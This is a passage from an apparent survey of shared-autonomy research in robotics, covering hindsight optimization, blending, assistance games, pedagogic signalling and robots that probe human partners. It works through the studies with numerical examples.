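Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in two teleoperation studies. In the first, 10 people with robotics experience used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization, but felt more in control with blending. On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, their average preference was 2.9, not significantly different from neutral. One participant had learned to work faster with hindsight optimization but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

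Some participants who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and steered only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, which suggests that it was approaching the object in a way they did not want.

In the feeding study, 22 people without disabilities used a two-axis joystick with three modes to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They tried both kinds of assistance, as well as direct teleoperation and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

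Blending helped for only 31 percent of the time and started helping after 29.4 seconds on average. With hindsight optimization, the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds. All three bites required the fork to point downwards, so the robot could turn the fork and bring it over the plate before knowing which bite the person wanted. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with hindsight optimization. Participants also succeeded more often with it than with blending or direct teleoperation. Compared with direct teleoperation, blending reduced joystick use but did not significantly improve success, time or the number of mode switches.

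The task suited hindsight optimization well because the hardest step came first and was the same for every bite. The blending system also measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest target, so it could not help from far away, even when the person's intention was clear. A blending system that used goal probabilities might have started helping sooner. The study therefore shows that waiting can waste most of the available help, but the 31 percent figure is not typical of blending in general.

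Participants liked hindsight optimization more than blending and ranked it higher, but it did not differ significantly from direct teleoperation on either measure. They felt less in control with each increase in the robot's role, from direct teleoperation to blending, hindsight optimization, and then full autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest of the four, but one participant complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes the same dilemma across the field, where too little autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload and too much can erode the sense of control.

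Hindsight optimization could also work against a person's useful correction. When the camera gave the wrong position for a bite, the robot kept pulling the fork back there while the person tried to move it away. Averaging over goals does not help, because the position of every goal on the list has the same kind of error. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such conflicts and reduce its help.

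### Wrapping gifts together

In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues tested hindsight optimization on the gift-wrapping task with 28 people, who tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. For each box the person might choose next, the robot calculated the lowest cost of stamping one of the others. It then averaged these costs, weighted by how likely the person was to choose each box, and updated the average as the person moved.

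The study compared this with a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order and with a predict-then-act robot. The predict-then-act robot waited until one box had a 50 percent probability of being the person's goal, then picked a different box to stamp and did not check the person's movements again until it had finished. The results below are for the 26 participants who followed the instructions.

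| Robot's method | Robot's time (s) | Total time (s) | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 | 58.6 | 12 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 | 60.6 | 8 |
| Hindsight optimization | 64.6 | 65.9 | 0 |

Collisions were brief, and with predict-then-act the robot's hand was within 8 centimetres of the person's for 0.44 percent of the time. People waited 0.46 seconds with hindsight optimization, compared with 1.62 seconds with the fixed order.

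Pellegrinelli and colleagues found no significant difference in total time between hindsight optimization and predict-then-act. In 2017, Javdani and colleagues reanalysed the same times with a less strict correction for multiple comparisons and found that predict-then-act was significantly faster. Hindsight optimization did not save time in either analysis, partly because the predict-then-act robot used a better motion planner, which could optimise a whole movement once the robot had chosen a box. But that robot also never reconsidered its choice, which may explain some of its collisions better than its prediction of a single goal does. Liu and colleagues' predictive robot kept replanning, which shows that a system can act on one likely goal without committing to it.

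Participants rated trials with a collision lower, but the robot's method made no significant difference to ratings beyond that. Together with the teleoperation studies, this suggests that people notice a robot getting in their way more readily than they notice saving a few seconds.

### Setting the weight without predicting the goal

Recent systems often start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows such a model whenever the person leaves the controls alone. This reverses the older arrangement, in which the person steers until the robot is confident. The instruction already states the task, but the model may still do the wrong one or get stuck, so the person uses the controls to correct the robot.

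Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for what happens when the person does steer. Takeover gives the person full control, and equal blending sets w to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ)).

The robot's share is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposite. Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation and 13 on a real robot arm. Workload scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

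| Rule | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the real arm (%) | Workload on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3 | 8.3 | none |
| Person alone | 44.0 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0 | 64.3 | 38.5 |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0 | 67.2 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5 | 77.4 | 36.2 |

With each of the three rules, people steered less than half the time. Equal blending did no better in simulation than the person alone, probably because one task required long movements opposite to the model's. Two equal and opposite commands with a weight of 0.5 cancel exactly, which is close to the exception in Dragan and Srinivasa's proof. The person could still escape by steering sideways, but could not go where they wanted.

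On the real arm, takeover had the highest success rate and received 6 of the 13 first-choice votes, while controlling the arm without assistance received none. The statistical tests compared each rule with teleoperation, not with the other rules, so they do not establish that takeover is best. As in the older studies, people seem to accept a very active robot more readily when they can stop it at once. Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with one expert user with quadriplegia, who succeeded at least as often with assistance as without it and finished faster.

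### Letting the person feel what the robot expects

People may also feel less in control because they cannot tell what the robot is trying to do. Chen, Xu and colleagues address this in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) with impedance control, which makes an arm respond to commands as if it were a weight attached to a spring and a damper. Their robot averages its commands for the different goals, weighted by each goal's probability, and blends the result with the person's command. It then adds a force that depends on the direction in which the person steers.

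While the robot is unsure of the goal, the arm resists movement by an amount proportional to

d₁ − d₂ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the person's command and the robot's preferred direction. The study used d₁ = 2, and d₂ grows with the robot's confidence. When its confidence is half of the threshold for active help, d₂ is 1. The resistance is then 1 in the robot's preferred direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction. Above the threshold, the resistance gives way to a spring-like pull, which is strongest when the person steers in the direction the robot prefers. The person can therefore notice what the robot expects from the way the arm moves, without looking at a screen.

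Twelve people grasped stationery with this system, with ordinary blending and with direct teleoperation. In some tasks they kept one goal, and in others they switched goals when they heard a sound, sometimes more than once. They were faster with ordinary blending than with teleoperation, and fastest with the added guidance. Blending alone did not reduce the disagreement between the person's and the robot's commands, and when people went back and forth between goals, the disagreement was worse than in teleoperation. The guidance reduced it, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred the guided system.

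This is a better result for users' experience than that of the 2017 grasping study, in which people did not prefer the faster help. But the added force also steers the arm towards the goal and away from positions in which its joints lose freedom of movement, so the study cannot separate the benefit of understanding the robot from the benefit of this extra help. Averaging the commands for several goals also reintroduces Trautman's problem, since the average of two safe routes may hit an obstacle.

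### Copilots trained by trial and error

Some forms of assistance don't use a list of goals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. A copilot trained this way takes in the current state and the person's command, then outputs either the command to execute or a correction to add to the person's. If pushes to the left usually come before a reward at the left bottle, the copilot learns to help left after such pushes, without calculating the probability that the person wants that bottle. A recent example is Zhou and colleagues' *Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, which trains a correction in a digital copy of the workspace with a simulated person at the controls.

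The designer still has to decide what earns a reward. Rewarding the copilot for reaching particular objects brings a list of goals back into training. Rewarding it only for avoiding collisions leaves the destination to the person, but doesn't train the copilot to help them get there faster. Training also takes many attempts, so simulated people are useful. If real users steer differently from the simulated ones, the copilot may misinterpret their input, and it has no explicit belief about the goal that a designer could inspect to find out why.

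### Correcting commands with diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model learns to produce realistic actions by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To correct a person's command, a system can add some noise to it and let the model remove that noise. The result is a similar command that looks more like the actions in the training data. Zhou and colleagues cite *To the Noise and Back* as an example of this approach and *FlashBack* as a version fast enough for real-time use. Like the blending weight, the amount of noise determines how much of the person's command is kept, from nearly all of it to almost none.

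Flow models also turn noise into actions, but they learn a velocity that carries each sample from one to the other. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, use the person's command to adjust this velocity while the model is generating an action. They treat the command u as an imprecise measurement of the action a that the person intends:

p(a | u) ∝ p(a) exp(−(u − a)² / 2σ²).

Here p(a) is the probability that the model gives to the action, and σ is the assumed imprecision of the command. In the example with the vase, suppose the model considers paths 20 centimetres to the left and right equally likely, and the person steers 8 centimetres to the left. With σ = 10 centimetres, the left path has a probability of 96 percent. With σ = 40 centimetres, it has only 55 percent, because the robot gives such an imprecise command little weight. In both cases the arm follows one of the two safe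 paths. If a blender had chosen the right-hand path and used w = 0.5, the arm would have passed 6 centimetres to the right of the centre and hit the vase.

The system approximates this formula, because computing it exactly would be too slow. It takes a spoken instruction and lets the model move the arm towards the object. When a camera on the wrist shows that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the robot asks the person to guide the last part. Song and colleagues chose this moment because such models usually interpret the task correctly but fail at precise contact. People had a lighter workload than with teleoperation, and the system succeeded more often than the model alone.

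Both approaches correct a command towards what is common in recordings of good actions, so they can wrongly correct a movement that is unusual but deliberate. Song and colleagues' system must also translate the joystick command into the joint movements that the model uses. It updates about 15 times a second, compared with 50 for Javdani and colleagues' much simpler calculation.

### Keeping the person's options open

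A robot can also help by preserving the person's ability to choose. The usual measure of this ability is empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that the person's next n actions can carry about the state that results:

E(x) = max I(u₁, …, uₙ; xₙ).

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and we take the maximum over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in n steps.

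Suppose the only outcomes that count are holding the left bottle and holding the right one, and the person has three moves remaining. If both bottles are still within reach after a move forward, the person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If a move to the left puts the right bottle out of reach, only one outcome remains and empowerment drops to zero. The robot therefore moves forward, as hindsight optimization does at a belief of 0.5, but without a model of how the person pushes or probabilities for the goals.

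This makes empowerment robust when the robot would misread the person, for example because the joystick feels reversed to them. But it also means that clear evidence of the person's goal does not change what the robot does. After five pushes to the left, a robot using hindsight optimization moves toward the left bottle, but one that only maximises empowerment still tries to keep the right bottle within reach, so the person has to complete the task without the robot's help or even against its resistance.

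The designer also has to decide which outcomes count as different. If every position of the arm counts as a separate outcome, the robot may prefer open space to the area around the bottles, because the arm can reach more positions from there. Many ordinary tasks are meant to remove options. Someone who screws the lid onto a jar can no longer pour from it, and a robot that values every option equally would treat this as a loss.

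## Planning with a person who takes the robot into account

Javdani and colleagues, like most designers of assistance, assume that the user steers as if the robot were not helping, but their own users did not always do this. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), an earlier paper on their grasping study, reports that one participant never pushed along one of the three axes in any trial with hindsight optimization, because the robot already moved the arm along that axis towards all the objects. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) lists the same problem as a limitation of its method, since users may let go of the joystick once they trust the robot to know the task. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) points out that users may also let go because the robot shows them that it has identified the right object.

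In the two-bottle example, suppose the person has pushed left once. At β = 1, the robot's belief in the left bottle is 0.88, and the arm starts to move left. The person then lets go. Suppose someone who wants the left bottle would let go 90 percent of the time, because the arm is already moving toward it, while someone who wants the right bottle would let go only 20 percent of the time and would otherwise push back. Letting go should then raise the robot's belief in the left bottle to 0.97, but a robot that assumes the person is acting alone leaves it at 0.88.

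People may also choose a push for what it tells the robot. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, model someone who favours actions that would lead an observer to the right goal. For a single push, their model is

P_show(u | g) ∝ P(g | u)^α,

where P(g | u) is the belief of an observer who assumes that the person is acting alone, and a larger α means that the person tries harder to be clear. At β = 1 and α = 2, someone who wants the left bottle pushes left 75 percent of the time instead of 57 percent, and pushes forward less often because that reveals nothing. A push to the left now favours the left bottle by 55 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. A robot that misses the signal needs two pushes to become as sure as it could be after one.

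### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a second decision-maker. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(x, u, a; θ). The game starts with a random draw of the state x and the reward parameters θ. Both players know the distribution behind this draw, but only the person sees θ. From then on, both see every state and every action. The best pair of policies maximises

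J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ R(x_t, u_t, a_t; θ)],

where π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the robot's, and γ is the discount factor.

If the designer fixes the person's policy π_H in advance and lets θ stand for a goal, the game becomes the hidden-goal problem. The person is then part of the environment, and the robot only has to find its best response by solving a POMDP. Hindsight optimization approximates this response. In the full game, the person's policy can also be chosen, and it can depend on what the robot currently believes.

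Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the full game also reduces to a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who, at each step, chooses the robot's action and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. The coordinator only needs to track the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than the general problem of two players with private information, but the number of rules grows quickly with the number of goals. With three moves and two bottles there are 3² = 9 rules, and with three moves and 20 goals there are about 3.5 billion.

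### How teaching arises

In an assistance game, the person teaches the robot because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them, even though teaching itself is not part of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

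Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person acting alone makes two staples. A robot that expects this infers only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which brings the total to 51. Two staples followed by 90 more would be worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 whenever θ is above 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each for any θ between 0.446 and 0.554, while someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

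How much the person can teach the robot depends on how rational the robot assumes the person is. In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate level of rationality. A robot that assumes perfect rationality expects the same route for many different rewards, so the person cannot show it which reward is right.

People teach when they know that someone is learning from them. In an online experiment that Ho and colleagues first presented in 2016, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route was clearer than the other. People who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 times for the others. In a second experiment, people lost points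 for stepping on tiles of certain colours. Those who were showing the task took detours across several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them, although this earned them nothing on the grid itself.

### The risk of expecting a lesson

A "literal" robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task, and a "pedagogic" robot assumes that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the robot does not know. They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

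1. The person teaches and the robot is pedagogic.
2. The person teaches and the robot is literal.
3. The person just does the task and the robot is literal.
4. The person just does the task and the robot is pedagogic.

The proof uses the fact that each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The pedagogic robot therefore does at least as well as the literal robot with a teacher, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot with someone who is just doing the task. The middle step is that the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is not teaching, which is true by the definition of a teacher. The bottle example shows the risk of assuming that the person is teaching. If someone who is not signalling slips to the right once, a literal robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to the wrong bottle, while a robot that assumes α = 2 assigns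 it 0.98.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. Only 70 percent of these people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, such a mixture of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal robot's. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways. A model that predicted their actions better did not help the pedagogic robot, because a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at identifying the reward behind them.

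### Agreeing on what a signal means

Even when both players want to communicate, they can fail if they follow different conventions. Suppose a person can tap the joystick or hold it, and neither action is penalized. "Tap for left, hold for right" works perfectly if both players follow it, and so does the reverse. If the person follows one convention and the robot follows the other, the robot picks the wrong bottle every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator avoids this by choosing both policies together, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the policy it chooses.

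Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for conventions that the person and the robot can each work out independently. In their example, the person adds a block to a stack of two, and then the robot adds another. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts alone and makes no mistakes. It then expects a person who wants the wide shape to always put their block at the side, and a person who wants the tall shape to do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, this is 0.33, so the robot still puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot is sure that they want the tall shape.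 The person therefore cannot get the wide shape with either move when b is below a third.

A person who anticipates how this robot will act has a reason to make their goal clearer. If they want the tall shape, they should put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side can then mean the wide shape. A robot that expects this convention can build either shape whatever its prior, and the signal doesn't set back the task because the block belongs there anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this level-k reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal that doesn't set back the task.

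They argue that such a robot is easier to control even if its model of the person is inaccurate. But people who do not know the convention may find it less helpful. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot is as likely to start at the side as on top, and if they start at the side, the pedagogic robot builds the wide shape. With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, the pedagogic robot would build the wrong shape for 40 percent of such people, and the literal robot for 20 percent. The two robots do equally well if half of the people follow the convention. However, people can learn the convention with practice, while the literal robot never builds the wide shape, however much they practice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test the method with people.

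In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead let the person and the assistant develop a convention over many rounds. In each round, the person acts on a preference, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Their algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

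The person's algorithm rarely changes its convention, so the assistant has time to adapt to each change. This approach suits two computer programs better than a person with a joystick, who will not follow a prescribed algorithm. A robot arm also rarely gets a reward signal that measures how good its last movement was.

### Helping someone who is still learning

In the standard assistance game, the person knows θ from the start, but in the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the person is still learning θ from payouts that the robot cannot see. The person's choice of slot machine is an input to the robot, as in teleoperation, and the robot decides which machine to play.

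If the person knows which machine is best and picks it most often, the robot can play their most frequent choice, and the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If the person is still learning which machine is best, the loss must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for anyone who plays such machines alone.

Copying the most frequent choice can also stop a person from learning. Suppose someone tries the drink on the left, finds it acceptable and asks for it again. If the robot keeps bringing that drink, they may never find out that they prefer the other one. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot and a learner can get permanently stuck on a worse slot machine in this way. The robot can prevent this by occasionally playing the other machines, less often as time passes. This works as long as the person picks the machine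 with the best average payout to date more often than any other machine.

A strategy that works poorly alone can be ideal for communicating with the robot. Someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" picks the same machine again after a win and a different one after a loss. Without help, they never settle on the best machine. But if every payout is either a win or a loss, the robot can infer the last payout from each choice and play as well as if it saw the payouts itself. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, this strategy lost 3.5 wins on average with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

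Chan and colleagues also trained robots on the false assumption that the person already knew the payouts. For four of the five learning strategies they tried, this help was worse than no help. In a version where the robot either played a machine itself or let the person play, robots trained to help a learner first tried all the machines, then watched what the person chose, then played the machine that seemed best. Robots trained to help an informed person skipped the first stage. All the learners were simulated, and a robot trained for one type often made things worse for another, so the method depends on knowing how real people learn.

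### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The hidden θ is the whole blueprint. Both players can move, place blocks and break them in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each correct change to a block adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1. The assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing little about the blueprint, but it needs to know a lot to add decorations.

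Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. Their own method separates predicting the blueprint from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

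- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of future reward
- probabilities for the type of block that belongs in each cell
- probabilities for the person's next action

To choose an action, the assistant runs many short simulations. In each one, it tries an action, samples a response from the person's predicted actions and averages the reward over the predicted blueprints. It adds the simulated response to the history, which updates the predicted blueprint. Unlike hindsight optimization, the search can therefore account for what the assistant would learn from the person's next actions. Training adjusts the network to match the actions the search favoured, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint and the person's actual moves.

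The training also needs a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people. Models that only maximised reward were far too fast, completing at least 96 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for real people. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow. The best model, piKL, searches for rewarding actions but favours those to which an imitation model assigns high probability. After 20 minutes it had completed 91 percent of the house, close to the 95 percent for people.

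In half of the recordings, the person had a human helper, so the model could learn some of how people act when they expect help. But the model did not adjust its strategy as the assistant learned, so the assistant was finding a best response to a person with a fixed strategy, as in the hidden-goal problem. This avoids the problem of agreeing on a convention but does not solve it.

The table shows how the simulated person did with different assistants.

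| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's block actions | Share built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | none |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Also trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Sixteen people each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human player. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two of them, it removed others itself.

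The study shows that an assistant can help real people without a short list of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about imitation in general, because the imitating assistant had only a few recordings of a human helper to learn from. Mistakes are also easy to fix in this game, since either player can remove a wrong block in one action, whereas a robot arm may not be able to undo a spill.

### What the robot cannot change

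In the standard assistance game, θ stays fixed throughout, so the robot cannot change what the person wants. It can still change what they do, for instance by moving towards a bottle so that they stop pushing, and what they know, for instance by getting a learner to try another machine. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preference vary between rounds but fix the whole sequence before play begins. They also proved that there are basic limits to learning how to help if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. To represent a robot that leads someone to want the other bottle, a designer needs a model in which the rewards can change.

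## Influencing what the person does while the goal stays fixed

Even when the person's goal stays fixed, a robot that predicts how people will react to its movements can choose movements to prompt reactions that would reveal the goal or help with the task.

### Testing a driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a simulated autonomous car that tests whether the driver in the next lane is attentive or distracted. The car learns little by staying in its own lane, because both kinds of driver carry on as before. If it edges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted one may not react.

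To plan such a test, the car needs a model of each kind of driver. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from recorded driving, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent distraction. For each plan it considers, the car works out how each kind of driver would respond and how much the response would change its belief. It chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[H(b) − H(b′) + λ r].

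Here b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after the response, and H is entropy. The ordinary driving reward r includes a penalty for collisions, and λ sets the weight of r relative to information gain.

Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The autonomous car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than a car that only watched. When drivers were distracted, it also moved back into its lane, braked less or reversed out of the intersection. But the test creates a small danger to see whether the driver avoids it, so it is riskiest with the distracted drivers it is supposed to detect. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) adds an explicit limit on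 risk when the car tests drivers during a lane merge.

Sadigh and colleagues expect that a robot arm using their method would commit to one goal to provoke a reaction. Suppose the robot considers both bottles equally likely and moves left as a test. As in the earlier example, someone who wants the left bottle lets go 90 percent of the time, and someone who wants the right one does so 20 percent of the time. The probability the robot assigns to the left bottle rises from 0.5 to 0.82 if the person lets go and falls to 0.11 if they do not. On average, the entropy of the robot's belief falls from 1 bit to 0.60, so the test provides 0.40 bits of information.

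### Critical decision points

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) defines a critical decision point as a state in which people with different goals would act differently. A cook holding kale who has to put it in either a pan or a bowl is at such a point, because the choice will show whether the dish is a stew or a salad. A cook who fetches an onion, by contrast, could be making many dishes.

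Their robot has a list of goals and, for each goal, a bank of policies for achieving it. Averaging the policies in a bank gives π̄_g(u | x, h), the probability that someone with goal g takes action u in state x after the history h. The robot then adds up the differences between these distributions over all pairs of goals:

M(x, h) = Σ D(π̄_g, π̄_g′).

D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With this distance, M in the bottle example is 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.81 at β = 3. In a narrow passage where the only possible push is forward, M would be zero. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a threshold that the designer chooses.

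M does not depend on the robot's belief, so the robot can calculate it in advance if the history does not matter. But M also counts disagreements between goals that the robot has already ruled out.

To steer the person towards a critical decision point, the robot builds a tree of possible futures. It considers each action it could take, predicts the person's response from the policies for the goal it thinks most likely, considers its own next actions, and so on to a fixed depth. Each future gets a score,

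J = λ₁ C_task + λ₂ C_info,

where C_task is low if the future helps with the task and C_info is low if it reveals a lot about the goal. The robot takes the first action of the future with the lowest score, observes the person's next action, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and builds a new tree.

### Thirty recipes

Ghose and colleagues first tested the method in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals. C_task favours general actions, such as fetching a spoon, that suit many recipes. These actions are unlikely to be wasted, and as the robot takes them, fewer general actions are left for the person, who soon has to take a specific one. For example, if the likely meals are parfait and oatmeal, the robot fetches a spoon, which both need. The person then fetches sugar, which only the parfait needs, and the robot responds by fetching a glass.

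To compute C_info, the cooking robot compares its current probabilities for the recipes with those it would have after an imagined future. It favors futures that would change these probabilities a lot, and it gives C_info ten times the weight of the task term. It looks four actions ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each step, which limits the tree to 5⁴ = 625 futures.

The study compared this robot with three others. One combined Sadigh and colleagues' information gain with a reward for actions that fit the most likely recipe. Another looked for critical decision points but ignored the history. The third used Bayesian Delegation, which infers what the partner is working on and helps with the most likely recipe. The table shows how many steps each pair took beyond the minimum, which averaged 18.7 in the simulation. In the two trials with a real robot arm, one of the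 researchers was the cook.

| Method | Simulation, 30 recipes | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In the simulation, the robot with the full method still made wrong guesses until about halfway through a meal, but it wasted few steps because its early actions suited many recipes. The information-gain robot committed too soon and fetched an onion for a smoothie.

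Both parts of the score contributed. With C_task alone, the robot kept choosing general actions when the meal needed specific ones, and with C_info alone, it predicted the recipe poorly. But the study did not test a robot that combined a preference for general actions with Sadigh and colleagues' information gain. The gap of about six steps may therefore come from that preference rather than from a better measure of information.

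It also helped that the task's rules didn't let either partner wait or repeat an action, and that the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. A real cook who had only specific actions left could wait for the robot to commit first.

### Hide-and-seek

The second test was a game in which the person has a reason to conceal the goal. A robot seeker chases another robot, which a person steers towards one of several hiding places. The seeker often cannot see the hider, so it does not know the full history. It calculates M in advance for every cell of the map and marks the cells where the hider's possible strategies differ most. It then looks five steps ahead and scores each future by

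J = (λ₁ C_task + λ₂ d) / b(g),

where d is the distance from the hider to the nearest marked cell, C_task includes the distance between the two robots, and b(g) is the seeker's belief in the strategy that this future assumes. Dividing by b(g) makes unlikely futures more costly.

A hider who sees the seeker makes an evasive move and then returns to the original route. The seeker shows itself to drive the hider towards a marked cell, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. It learns from this free choice and uses the evasive reaction only to bring the hider to a place where the choice is informative, whereas Sadigh and colleagues' car learns from the reaction itself. A seeker that only chased the hider kept triggering evasive moves, which made its estimate of the hider's strategy inaccurate.

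In all four simulated environments, the seeker caught the hider sooner than seekers that explored at random or chased directly. With real robots, it took 27 time steps on average, 39 fewer than random exploration and 24 fewer than direct chasing. However, a researcher drove the hider and followed strategies from the seeker's list, so neither the game nor the cooking task shows how well the method works with people who choose their own strategy.

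### The case against probing

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani and colleagues argue that the robot doesn't need to probe deliberately for information, because a joystick user constantly provides input. They cite research in other domains with constant input, where hindsight optimization did about as well as methods that gather information deliberately. They also see an advantage in the fact that the robot will not oppose the user to learn something.

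The bottle example shows how much this argument depends on constant input. If the robot moves forward and the person keeps steering with β = 1, the next push provides 0.31 bits on average, 0.09 fewer than the 0.40 from the test. At even odds, the test's cost is 0.5 higher than that of moving forward, so the test is worthwhile only if a bit is worth at least 5.6. But if the person leaves the joystick alone while the arm moves forward, the robot learns nothing without the test, so the test is worthwhile if a bit is worth at least 1.3.

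The cooking task is closer to the second case, because the person acts only once per turn and many early actions suit several recipes. The robot's probing is also less likely to work against the person. Fetching water helps with most of the recipes, while an arm that commits to one of two equally likely bottles moves toward the wrong one half the time.

There is less evidence on whether probing frustrates people. They may dislike being probed for information, but a robot's movement may bother them less than a question from it. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed.

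### Planning through the person's response

A robot can also use people's reactions to get something done. Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other drivers will go and planned to stay out of their way, which makes them defensive. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead had the car predict how a driver would respond to each of its possible plans:

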